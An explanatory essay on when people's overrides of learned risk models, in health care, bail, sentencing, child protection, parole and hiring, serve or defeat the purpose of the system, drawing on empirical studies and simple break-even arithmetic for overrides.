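# When human overrides of learned models defeat a system's purpose

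## What is overridden, and what the system is for

Hospitals, courts, lenders and many other organisations use learned models to help them decide individual cases. A learned model is a rule for producing scores, labels or actions whose parameters its developers have fitted to data. This includes a simple points scale if its weights come from a statistical analysis of past cases, but not one that a committee writes from experience, though that can do similar work. A model's output is what it returns for one case, such as a risk score, a label on an image, a recommendation or, in a car or an insulin pump, a control action.

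People often replace these outputs or add to them. A doctor enrols a patient whom the model ranked low, a bank sets the score aside for a whole category of customers, or an applicant's own statement replaces what the model inferred about him. Some of these changes help the system do its job, while others leave it running but defeat its purpose. To tell them apart, one has to know exactly what the person replaced and what the system was for.

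### From a patient's record to a decision

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial model that American health systems use widely. The makers of such models rarely let outsiders look inside them, but the researchers had this one's inputs, outputs and training objective, as well as patients' later health records. The model helps health systems choose patients for high-risk care management, a programme that gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and closer coordination of their treatment. Places are few because the programme is expensive.

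At the large academic hospital in the study, a model scores each patient using the past year's insurance claims. Its inputs include age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and itemised costs, but not race. The model's target, meaning the quantity it was trained to predict, was the patient's total medical spending over the following year. The hospital automatically identifies patients who score above the 97th percentile for the programme. For those above the 55th, the primary care doctor receives information from the patient's records and a prompt to consider whether the patient would benefit. Enrolment then depends on how the doctor responds and on administrative conditions, such as living outside a nursing home. Enrolled patients made up 1.3 per cent of the observations in the data, although the automatic threshold alone covers the top 3 per cent, so the score alone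 does not determine who enrols.

The data don't determine where to set the thresholds. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in courts, treats the choice as normative, because a lower threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) separates predictions from recommendations on similar grounds, because a recommendation maps predictions to actions, and the same prediction is compatible with many recommendations.

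The distinction between a prediction and a recommendation has measurable effects. Before June 2011, Kentucky judges setting bail saw a defendant's predicted risk but no recommendation. From that month, they also saw a recommendation not to require money bail if the risk score was below a cut-off. The predictions stayed the same, but lenient decisions in low- and moderate-risk cases rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, a relative increase of roughly half. Albright interprets this as a change in incentives, since a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame with the legislature if the defendant is rearrested. The change also affected what counts as an override, because a judge who required money bail from a moderate-risk defendant in July 2011 departed from a recommendation, while a judge who made the same decision on the same score in May did not.

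Dyevre and Shahvaroughi formalize the path from data to decision. Let Y be the outcome of interest, such as rearrest, and X the recorded facts of the case. The model's prediction is Ŷ_M = f(X). The judge's prediction is Ŷ_H = g(X, U, ε), where U stands for informative facts that the data omit, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε for noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's demeanour. The judge then makes a decision D, which may also reflect considerations that are not predictions, such as retribution. So a judge can depart from the model's output for two reasons. Her own prediction may differ from the model's because of U or ε, or she may accept the model's prediction but have a goal other than a low Y.

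### Replacing an output and adding to it

An override is a human decision that replaces the model's output in a single case. In the hospital, if the automatic threshold selects a patient for the programme and a doctor keeps her out, the doctor overrides the model.

Other changes enter at other points along the path. A human label is an answer from someone other than the person the case is about, and it can serve as the output or as training data. A nurse's count of the active chronic conditions in the patient's chart would be a human label. A self-report is an answer from the person the case is about. For example, the patient says that she can no longer climb the stairs, and the clinic records this in place of what the model would infer from her claims. A standing override is a human rule, exception list or setting that replaces the output for a whole class of cases, such as an instruction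 to enrol every dialysis patient whatever the score. It takes effect without anyone having to look at the individual patient, which makes it both attractive and dangerous.

Each of these can replace an output, so that it no longer has any bearing on the decision, or supplement it, so that it remains one consideration among several. A doctor who receives a prompt about a patient at the 60th percentile is supplementing the output, because the prompt is a request for her judgement and recommends nothing. She therefore does not override the system if she decides against enrolment.

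This affects the most common statistic in the field, the override rate, which is the share of outputs that people replace. The rate means little unless one knows what the output was meant to get people to do. About 45 per cent of patients score above the 55th percentile, and only 1.3 per cent of observations ended in enrolment. An analyst who mistook every prompt for a recommendation to enrol would therefore report that doctors override the model at least 97 times in 100, when none of those cases should count as an override.

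### Purpose

A system's purpose is what somebody adopted it to do, and it has three parts. The first is the result sought, such as fewer medical crises or less crime. The second is the properties the adopter wants for their own sake: speed, consistency between cases, freedom from manual work, or independence from what the subject says. The third is the limits the system must respect while pursuing the result, such as not treating people differently by race. This is a working division for comparing cases from medicine, courts and engineering, and no statute or standard sets it out.

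Wanted properties need to be separated from results because an override can improve the result and still defeat the purpose. Suppose a company buys a model so that no clerk has to read invoices, and a careful manager then has a clerk check every one. The error rate falls, but the company loses the benefit it bought the model for. Similarly, if an agency installs a model because applicants misstate their circumstances, letting applicants correct the output by assertion makes it depend on their word again, even if most of them tell the truth. Overrides can also undermine consistency. Albright names standardisation as one important reason for adopting algorithmic tools in criminal courts, but in Kentucky Black defendants gained less from a lenient recommendation than white defendants with identical scores. Most of the gap arose because judges whose caseloads included more Black defendants responded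 less to the recommendations. Each of those decisions might be defensible on its own even though the decisions as a whole are inconsistent.

A system's purpose can be inferred from a contract, a statute, the maker's instructions or published statements, or the training target. Lawyers call a purpose fixed by one of these documents an "intended purpose", though the term's meaning differs between bodies of law. These sources often conflict because different people produce them for different ends. Legislators write about outcomes, a supplier's lawyers write with liability in mind, and developers have to choose a target from whatever the data record. When the data don't record what people care about, developers choose a stand-in, called a proxy.

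Sources on what a system is for can differ widely, as they do for Virginia's sentencing tool. The Code of Virginia required the state's Criminal Sentencing Commission to develop an instrument to predict the relative risk that a felon would become a threat to public safety. The Commission then had to determine whether the state could feasibly place 25 per cent of certain felons in alternatives to prison, "with due regard for public safety needs". The law therefore set out a result and a limit, but the Commission still had to decide what the 25 per cent was a share of. *Risk Assessment A New Approach to Sentencing Non Violent Offenders* reports that it chose nonviolent offenders who would otherwise have gone to jail or prison. The training target was different again. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, the tool predicts whether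 a person will have a new felony conviction within three years of returning to the community. That target counts a felony conviction for theft but misses an assault that the police never solve.

The training target is the weakest evidence of purpose among these sources, because developers choose it as a means to an end and are limited to data that happened to be recorded. It is also the only source that the model's output directly reflects. A person can therefore contradict the output without contradicting anything the adopter wanted.

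### A cost score and a sick patient

The health model is the best-documented example. Its stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs, but it was trained to predict spending. Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White, using data from 2013 to 2015. If the score had measured need equally well for both groups, patients with the same score would have been about equally ill. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Measures of blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

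The model was, however, close to even-handed in predicting cost, its actual target. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients. The paper attributes this gap to poverty-related barriers to access and to how the health system treats Black patients and how much they trust it, but does not estimate how much each contributes. A model that predicts these costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are. The researchers simulated a fairer ranking by replacing healthier White patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

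Suppose a doctor enrols a patient with seven chronic conditions and a middling score. She may accept both the prediction that this patient will cost the insurer little next year and the programme's goal of helping the people who need it most. In that case, she rejects only the assumption that low cost means low need, and her override serves the system's purpose even though it contradicts the model's output.

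Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether doctors did this by comparing the patients who actually enrolled with groups of the same size chosen by four simulated rules.

| How patients enter the programme | Black patients, % of those enrolled | Share of all costs, % | Share of all active chronic conditions, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Random draw among patients with similar scores | 18.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
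| Sickest (by predicted conditions) among patients with similar scores | 26.9 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Highest predicted number of conditions | 29.2 | 6.7 | 7.6 |

The paper concludes that doctors redressed a small part of the bias, but even that overstates the evidence, because the difference between 19.2 and 18.3 per cent is well within chance (P = 0.83). The last column shows that the patients who enrolled had no more illness than a random draw of patients with the same scores, and accounted for less of the cost. Human decisions had therefore moved enrolment away from cost, the model's target, without moving it towards need. The simulations leave out the eligibility rules and other unrecorded factors, so the doctors may be less to blame than the table suggests. Still, the opportunity to override the model did not correct for its use of cost as a proxy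 for need.

Even a doctor who cared only about saving money had grounds to depart from the score. Obermeyer and colleagues grant that cost reduction was part of the programme's goal and that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, common across the industry. But they point out that such programmes work by preventing the acute crises that end in hospital, while spending on primary care and home help goes up. Avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, is therefore a closer target than total cost. When the researchers trained a model on each, Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the top-scoring group under the total-cost model and 21.0 per cent under the avoidable-cost model.

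The maker, however, described the recommendation as "just one of many data elements" for selecting patients, in a reply that Albright quotes. On that account, the system was designed to let doctors depart from the recommendation and make the final choice. This is a fair description of the intended use but a weak reassurance, given how little the doctors' choices changed and that in Kentucky a recommendation shifted judges' decisions even though they had plenty else to consider.

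Changing the model's target did work. The researchers and the manufacturer kept the data and the training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined cost and health. On a national dataset of about 3.7 million patients, this cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent. Changing the target is not an override of any kind, because the output still comes from the model.

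### Young defendants in Virginia

Judges in Virginia departed from a risk score for reasons that are harder to reconcile with the score's purpose. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free prison beds for them, it set out to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders to other punishments, and it used the risk tool to choose which ones. The Commission analysed 1,500 past offenders and gave points for the type of offence, age, gender, employment, marital status and criminal record. The tool counts as a learned model because its weights derive from data, though in court it is a worksheet that a probation officer or prosecutor fills in. From July 2002, the sheet that the judge received had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" if the offender scored below the cut-off, but the judge remained free to ignore the recommendation.

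Stevenson and Doleac first compared defendants just on either side of the cut-off, who differ in little except the recommendation. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. So the tick mattered. Judges nevertheless followed it in only 44 per cent of the cases that had one. ("Judges" is shorthand here, since most felony convictions come from guilty pleas in which prosecutors have a large say.)

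Age accounts for some of the departures. Being under 30 adds 13 points to the score, more than the 9 points for five or more previous spells in adult jail or prison. Yet among defendants with the same score and the same guideline sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert those under 23, whether or not the tool recommended diversion. Youth raises the risk of reoffending, but courts have long treated it as a reason for leniency because young people are less culpable.

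Judges may have deviated because they thought the score was wrong about these defendants, or because they wanted something besides low risk. Stevenson and Doleac built a second risk score from a wider set of records to see whether judges were picking up risk that the official tool had missed. They found no sign of this, as the second score did not predict when judges would deviate. In a stricter test in Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023), defendants under 23 still received sentences about 23 per cent shorter with the official score, the guideline sentence, the individual judge and an alternative risk score all held constant.

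This suggests that judges were overriding the goal rather than the prediction, though it does not settle the matter. The alternative score is also based on recorded facts, so judges may have responded to something they saw in the courtroom. The official score also predicted poorly. It gives a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not 57.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A judge could reasonably distrust such a tool, but distrust alone would not lead to sentences that so consistently favour the young. In the journal version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) call the pattern "suggestive of alternative objectives", which seems about right.

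Some judges may not have known there was a conflict to resolve. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) cites a survey in which 29 per cent of Virginia judges were "very familiar" with the tool they used and 22 per cent were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar. A judge who does not know that youth raises the score may give a young man a longer sentence for being high-risk while believing that youth calls for a shorter one.

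Whether the departures defeated the system's purpose depends on which part of that purpose we consider. Diverting a high-scoring 20-year-old frees a prison bed, as the legislature wanted, but it also leaves someone at liberty who is more likely than most to reoffend. Refusing to divert a low-scoring defendant does the opposite of what the tool was meant to do, and judges refused more than half of the recommendations to divert. The guidelines made refusing easy. Judges had to give written reasons only for sentences outside the guidelines, and the usual jail term still complied even when the tool recommended diversion. Because judges didn't have to explain these refusals, we can only infer their motives.

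Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible with ineligible defendants before and after the tool arrived, and found no net change in incarceration among nonviolent offenders and no robust fall in reoffending. Overrides explain only part of these poor results. Judges also seem to have treated a missing tick as advice to imprison, although the tool gave no such advice. They were not overriding the tool in those cases, but the extra jail terms for people above the cut-off appear to have offset the diversions below it.

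Full adherence to the tool would also have had a drawback, because it would have shifted more of the punishment onto young defendants. After the tool was introduced, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 15 points, and relative sentence length would have risen by about 45 per cent (the working paper's introduction gives 53). The published version finds that strict adherence would also have reduced incarceration overall, but the result depends on how one defines adherence. Four simulations in Stevenson and Doleac's appendix range from a fall of 19 percentage points in the chance of incarceration to a rise of 5.

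A defender of the judges can say that the legislature placed the tool inside a sentencing system that already took culpability into account, and kept its guidelines voluntary so that judges could continue to consider it. That is a good defence of leniency towards the young, but not of everything the judges did with the same freedom. In the appendix's strictest comparison, Black defendants received sentences roughly an eighth longer than others with the same scores and guideline sentences, and no reading of the statute makes that part of the plan. The judges' power to depart from the score protected one limit that many people would want courts to respect and breached another. Counting how often judges overrode the tool would not separate the two. That requires asking, for each override, which part of the system's purpose it affects and whether that part survives.

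## When an override improves the decision

When a person and a model are after the same result, an override helps if the output was wrong and harms if it was right. Defenders of human review often point out that every model makes mistakes. That is true, but a reviewer also has to find the mistakes without disturbing too many of the outputs that were right, and some simple arithmetic shows how hard this is. (The arithmetic doesn't cover a judge who accepts the prediction but wants something other than low risk, as some in Virginia seem to have done.)

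### The break-even condition

Take a decision with two possible outputs, such as detain or release, and suppose that a mistake costs the same in either direction. To override an output is then to switch to the other one. Let *k* be the number of overrides and *q* the share of them in which the model was wrong. The overrides remove *kq* errors and add *k*(1 − *q*), so the total number of errors changes by

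*k*(1 − 2*q*).

This is negative only when *q* is greater than one half, so overrides reduce errors only if the model is wrong in more than half of the cases that people override.

Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer overrides 100 cases at random. The model is wrong in about 10 of those, so she fixes 10 errors and adds 90, and the total number of errors rises from 100 to 180. To break even, she would have to pick cases in which the model is wrong half the time, five times its overall error rate. Even if she spots errors three times better than chance, so that the model is wrong in 30 of the 100 cases she picks, the total still rises to 140.

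The more accurate the model, the more selective reviewers have to be:

| Model's errors in 1,000 cases | Errors after 100 random overrides | Break-even: share of errors among overridden cases, relative to the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 108 | 50 times |
| 100 | 180 | 5 times |
| 300 | 340 | 1.7 times |

A model's error rate also limits how often reviewers can usefully override it. If a model makes 100 errors and a reviewer overrides 200 cases, she gains nothing even if she catches every error, because she also replaces 100 correct outputs with wrong ones. Overriding at more than twice the model's error rate adds more errors than it removes, however skilled the reviewers are.

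In practice, mistakes rarely cost the same in both directions. Let *a* be the cost of leaving a wrong output in place and *b* the cost of replacing a right one. An override then pays on average if *qa* > (1 − *q*)*b*, or equivalently if

*q* > *b* / (*a* + *b*).

If both kinds of error are equally bad, a worker should override the model whenever she thinks it is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose instead that a child-protection hotline considers it nine times as bad to miss a child in danger as to investigate a family needlessly. If the model advises against an investigation, the worker should override it whenever she puts the chance of danger above 10 per cent. If the model advises an investigation, she should override it only when she is more than 90 per cent sure that the child is safe. Overrides are therefore easy to justify when the model advises against investigating and very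 hard to justify when it advises investigating, so we can learn very little from a single override rate that combines the two.

A well-chosen cut-off takes these consequences into account. If the model's probabilities are accurate and its developers set the cut-off at 10 per cent, it will recommend an investigation whenever the chance of danger, given the recorded facts, is above 10 per cent. The worker can't improve on this just by being more cautious. She needs information that the model lacks, or has to use the recorded facts better than it does.

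### Private information and human error

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a justified override. A formula predicts that a certain professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but we learn that he has just broken his leg. We should drop the prediction, because the formula doesn't account for broken legs and a broken leg will almost certainly keep him at home. Economists call facts that the person has and the model lacks "private information".

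A broken leg easily meets the break-even condition. Most of what people notice about a case, such as a nervous manner or an unusual address, is weaker evidence that may shift the odds slightly or not at all. But weak evidence doesn't always feel weak. A vivid recent event can sway a decision-maker far more than it should, and she can't tell from the experience of being swayed whether she has found a broken leg.

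*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two opposite ways people respond to a tool. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is still more accurate than the person. It produces overrides that fall short of the break-even point. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a tool's output without enough checking, and so to miss errors that people had the information to catch. It leads to errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when someone acts on a false alarm despite evidence against it.

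Researchers have mostly studied automation bias in cockpits, medical diagnosis and fault control, where there is a correct answer that a person could in principle find. They have studied algorithm aversion mostly in forecasting, for example of sales or students' results, where every forecaster is bound to be wrong sometimes. Time pressure and complex tasks seem to increase over-reliance, while having to answer for one's decisions seems to reduce it. People are more willing to use a tool when they have some control over its output.

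Neither tendency is universal. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) also cites experiments in which lay people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. In another study it cites, by Sele and Chugunova, human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. Reviewers who behave this way do worse than reviewers who override at random.

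### Bail judges and the people they detain

The most thorough field test of overrides is *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which covers 62 judges who decided 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The *Review of Economic Studies* published it in 2025 with the same main findings.

The city's tool is a points scale. Its developers chose items that were statistically associated with misconduct. It gives each defendant one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date and another for the risk of a new arrest. The tool recommends detaining defendants who get the top score for a new arrest, about 16 per cent of cases. It recommends releasing the rest, often with regular check-ins. Judges may override it for any reason. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants it recommended releasing and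 released 54 per cent of those it recommended detaining, overriding 18 per cent of its recommendations overall.

This setting is good for measuring whether overrides help, for two reasons. The law allows judges to consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, so the goal is narrow and the courts record whether it is met. The tool also leaves a lot of room for improvement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the six pretrial instruments in one systematic review scored between 64 and 73 per cent, on the same measure that gave Virginia's sentencing tool 57.9 per cent and would give chance 50.

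The judges cannot be graded by comparing the misconduct of the people they released with that of the people the tool would have released. The problem is selective labels, which means that the true outcome is seen only for cases decided one way. If a judge detains someone whom the tool would have released, nobody learns whether he would have come to court. Different assumptions about the missing outcomes can produce almost any answer. The share of judges who did worse than the tool ranged from 0 to 98 per cent when the researchers assumed first that no detained defendant would have misbehaved, and then that all of them would have.

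Their solution relies on the court's rota, which sends defendants to whichever judge is on shift. Among people arrested at similar times, each judge therefore sees a similar mix, but the judges' release rates range from just over 70 per cent to more than 95 per cent. If one judge releases practically everyone with a risk score up to some cut-off, the misconduct rate among those people shows how the whole group behaves when free, including those whom stricter judges would have locked up. Where no judge is that lenient, the researchers plotted judges' misconduct rates against their release rates and extended the line to a release rate of 100 per cent. Repeating this for a range of cut-offs gave them the misconduct rate that the tool would produce at any release rate in the judges' range.

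They could then compare each judge with the tool at her own release rate. If *M*ⱼ is the misconduct rate among the people whom judge *j* released, and *M*ₛ₍ⱼ₎ the rate if she had released the same number of people strictly in order of score, the effect of her discretion is

Δ*M*ⱼ = *M*ⱼ − *M*ₛ₍ⱼ₎.

A positive number means the judge's discretion made decisions less accurate. Fixing the release rate removes the problem of how to weigh different errors, because a judge who is more lenient than the tool's designers but ranks defendants as the tool does scores zero. It also changes the break-even condition, because each defendant she detains against the ranking is now paired with one she releases against it. The swap helps if the person she detained was the riskier of the two.

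By this measure, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the tool and 10 per cent did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. The researchers estimate that 69 per cent of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

The result held up well when the researchers changed their assumptions. It was 91 per cent when they weighted each type of misconduct by its social cost, and at least 87 per cent when they extended the lines only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that. It was at least 74 per cent in every group of defendants they examined, whether by race, age, education or charge. Ninety-five per cent of the judges did worse than a more sophisticated model built with the same inputs.

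The claim about random release is less certain. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under half to nearly all. The researchers also observe that the judges could have had a lower misconduct rate by releasing everybody, since they estimate a rate of 14.7 per cent for all defendants and 15.9 per cent for those the judges released. But releasing everybody would have increased the number of incidents from about 13 to nearly 15 for every 100 people arrested, because the judges released only 83 per cent of defendants.

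### What marks the better judges

The individual estimates are too noisy to grade each judge reliably, so Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who had at least a 90 per cent probability of having done worse than the tool from the rest, who formed the better group. The better group did not override less often, and it did not differ clearly in years of experience, sex, race, politics or legal training. Police work was the only background that mattered, as former officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

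Both groups also used the recorded facts in much the same way. They released similar people at each score, and both were considerably harsher than the tool on defendants already on probation or parole. To see what else influenced the judges, the researchers trained a model to imitate each group's release decisions from the recorded facts alone. The two models performed almost identically, and both did a little worse than the tool. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, but the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The weaker judges would have done better by consistently weighing the recorded facts as they usually did and ignoring everything else.

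In the records, the weaker judges were harsher on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although these facts did little to predict misconduct. They were more lenient than the better judges towards people who had a violent charge against an adult or whose files noted aggravating factors, both of which did predict misconduct. They also relied more on money bail, which requires guessing what a defendant can afford. The better judges were more likely to order supervision or treatment for drugs and alcohol. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones said they put less weight on demographic facts such as race, and more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

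The clearest sign of overreaction came after hearings about serious violence. Judges occasionally hear the case of someone arrested for a crime such as homicide or rape while on pretrial release. Usually another judge had released that person, and the case provides almost no information about the next defendant. Yet judges' release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points over the four shifts after such a hearing. The drop came from the weaker judges and mainly affected people the tool recommended releasing. Non-white defendants became 10 points less likely to be released, while the rate for white defendants changed by less than 1 point, which could be due to chance. Misconduct among those released barely changed, as we would expect if the extra detentions had nothing to do with risk. By the fourth shift, release rates were back to normal.

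These contrasts are only suggestive. The better group includes judges who may not in fact beat the tool, and the researchers chose its members by their results, which inflates the group's average. The estimate that 10 per cent of judges beat the tool has a standard error of 6 points, so it does not strictly exclude zero. But judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, which luck alone would not produce. The better judges were also generally fairer, with smaller gaps in release between white and non-white defendants of equal risk. A few people probably can improve on the tool.

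### Call workers and a faulty score

De-Arteaga and colleagues report a more encouraging case from the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls about possible abuse or neglect, a worker decides whether to screen it in for investigation. Since August 2016, a model has given most calls a score from 1 to 20, based on the family's administrative records. The model predicts whether a child will end up in care or be the subject of another call. If the predicted risk of placement in care is high enough, the screen shows a "mandatory" flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

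For more than a year, some of the scores were wrong because the software that fetched each family's records often returned zeros instead of counts or warning signs. Most scores were right or nearly right, but others were far off. The researchers later recalculated what each score should have been, which let them see what workers did when the model failed without anyone knowing, a situation it would have been unethical to create deliberately.

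The workers did use the tool. They still screened in about 45 per cent of calls after it arrived, but they shifted their investigations towards families with high scores. But they did not follow it blindly. Among calls that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. Workers also screened in about the same share of families who should have had the mandatory flag however low the displayed score was, so they must have been getting the relevant facts from somewhere else.

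Workers were less good at catching scores that were too high. They screened in 66 per cent of all calls with a mandatory flag, and 57 per cent of calls flagged by mistake. Outside the highest range of scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no marked difference in how workers responded to overstated and correct scores. They also describe a study in Maryland that found the reverse. Clerical errors had distorted the sentences recommended to judges, who tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh but follow those that were too lenient for violent offences. People evidently don't have a general ability to spot errors in both directions.

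Unlike the bail study, the hotline study mainly tested whether workers' decisions matched the corrected score. The researchers also checked whether a caseworker who visited the family opened a case. Caseworkers did so in more than half of the investigated calls with understated scores between 11 and 15, and in about 15 per cent of the other investigated calls in that range. This supports the workers' judgement, but selective labels limit this result too, because nobody visited the families whom workers screened out. The evidence shows that people can partly compensate for a wrong score, but not whether their overrides improve on a correct one.

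Cheng and colleagues (2022), as summarised by Lee and colleagues, later compared the decisions of workers at the same hotline with those the model alone would have produced. The gap in screen-in rates between Black and white children was 20 per cent under the model and 9 per cent under the workers. The narrower gap counts in the workers' favour if equal treatment is one of the limits on the system, but it does not by itself show that they chose the right families.

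*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, suggests that risk scores can also improve workers' decisions. It compares child-protection workers who had access to a score with workers who did not, and reports that access reduced the over-investigation of Black children with low scores, perhaps because the score gave workers something other than a stereotype to compare a child with. The two findings are compatible, since workers with a score can be more even-handed than both the score alone and workers without one. But the experiment identifies low-risk children by the score itself, so it can't reveal cases in which the score was too low.

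### Parole officers and hiring managers

Parole officers in Georgia receive a risk score from 1 to 10 and a recommended level of supervision: standard, high or specialised. Officers can choose a stricter or more lenient level. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, examined 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were next to a boundary between levels. Officers overrode the recommendation in about a quarter of these cases. Parolees they moved to stricter supervision were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be arrested again within three years than those they kept at the recommended level. Moving people to a more lenient level made no detectable difference to rearrests.

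All the parolees were at liberty, so the outcome is recorded for every one of them. But the override also changes the outcome. Closer supervision may reduce offending for anyone who gets it, in which case the officers could have done as well by picking people at random. Stricter supervision was associated with fewer arrests, but the results do not show that officers knew who needed it.

Assamidanov and Powell argue that the true benefit is probably larger than their estimate, because officers would tend to choose the most dangerous people for strict supervision. Their figures make that less certain. The parolees whom officers moved to stricter supervision had more convictions for violence, but they were also slightly older and had fewer prior arrests for felonies, property crimes and drugs, so some of them may have been less likely to be arrested again whatever the officers did. The finding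 on leniency is more useful for a department with limited staff. If officers can relax supervision for some people without more arrests, they have more time for others, though the data can't rule out a small increase in arrests.

In hiring, the evidence is closer to that from the bail courts. Angelova and colleagues report that Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that managers who often overrode a hiring tool's recommendations made worse hires overall. Managers meet the candidates and know the job, so they should have plenty of private information. If they used it well, frequent overrides should have led to hires that were at least as good.

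### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because their models failed in different ways. The hotline's software had lost facts that were still in the county's database, where a worker who opened the file could see them. The bail tool's inputs were correct. It erred mainly because nobody can tell from a criminal record exactly who will miss a court date, and a judge faces the same uncertainty. A reviewer can find missing or corrupted inputs, much as in the broken-leg case, but has no way to spot ordinary forecasting error.

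The two groups also had different information to work from. The hotline workers heard the call, could search hundreds of items in the county's records, and had learned the job before there was a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that all of this helped, and wonder whether workers trained after the tool arrived would do as well. They also suspect that displaying the model's inputs could have helped by exposing the false zeros, or hurt by persuading workers that they needn't check the file. The bail judges had little new information to base an override on. They generally made up their minds from a short report before the hearing, which usually lasted under five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything.

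More context can improve decisions. Angelova and colleagues cite an experiment in which professional radiologists who received a model's predictions made no more correct decisions on average unless they also received contextual information about the patient. Expertise may also matter. In another study they cite, doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they knew when the guidelines didn't fit. But most of doctors' departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification in how patients respond to treatment, so expertise in general is not enough.

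What people are held accountable for also shapes which overrides they make. A judge may hear about it if someone she releases commits a crime, but no one finds out when she detains someone who would have been harmless. Selective labels therefore distort a judge's own experience as well as the researcher's data, making that experience hard to learn from. This may be one reason why longer service as a judge did not predict better overrides. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback on released defendants who went on to misbehave, which would help with mistaken releases but not mistaken detentions.

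A recommendation changes these incentives. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models it as a default with a penalty for departing from it, as when a judge hesitates to overrule a high-risk score or a doctor fears the consequences of ignoring a recommended procedure. Albright's results from Kentucky fit this account. If there is such a penalty, people will override less often, even in some cases where overriding would have helped. The penalty could in principle discourage bad overrides more than good ones, since a person with strong evidence has more reason to accept it. At the hotline, workers were more willing to seek a supervisor's approval when the flag was wrong than when it was right, although the approval process may not have caused this difference.

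Some people avoid a formal override by changing what goes into the model. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services, most of them in Virginia. Officers there can formally override a recommendation if they give the court a written reason. Many also admitted to adjusting the inputs or the output informally, for moral, political or professional reasons. One officer had to record whether defendants worked at least 20 hours a week. He counted people who were paid off the books, because he thought the question was about how they spent their time, not whether they paid income tax. He may well have been right, but his decision was not recorded as an override. Researchers who count only formal overrides will miss such cases and treat the resulting score as the model's own.

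### People and AI together

Reviews of laboratory work suggest that combining people with a model does not guarantee improvement. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did statistically significantly worse than whichever of the two performed better alone, though it could still beat people working without help. Combinations often fell short on decision tasks and showed more promise on tasks that involved creating something. They were also more likely to succeed where people alone outperformed the AI.

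The break-even condition makes this last pattern unsurprising. People who are better than the model at a task can often tell when it is wrong, but when the model is better, most of their disagreements with it will be their own mistakes. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and models have improved a lot since then, so the averages may describe today's systems poorly. Better models should make helpful overrides rarer when the person and the model see the same facts, but they don't reduce the value of a fact that the model never receives.

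More recent field evidence shows that experts can also avoid relying heavily on a model. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university during the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They trained two models on slightly different sets of past applications. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they placed more than 70 per cent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. The researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers saw beside each application. Seeing the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two scores were far apart.

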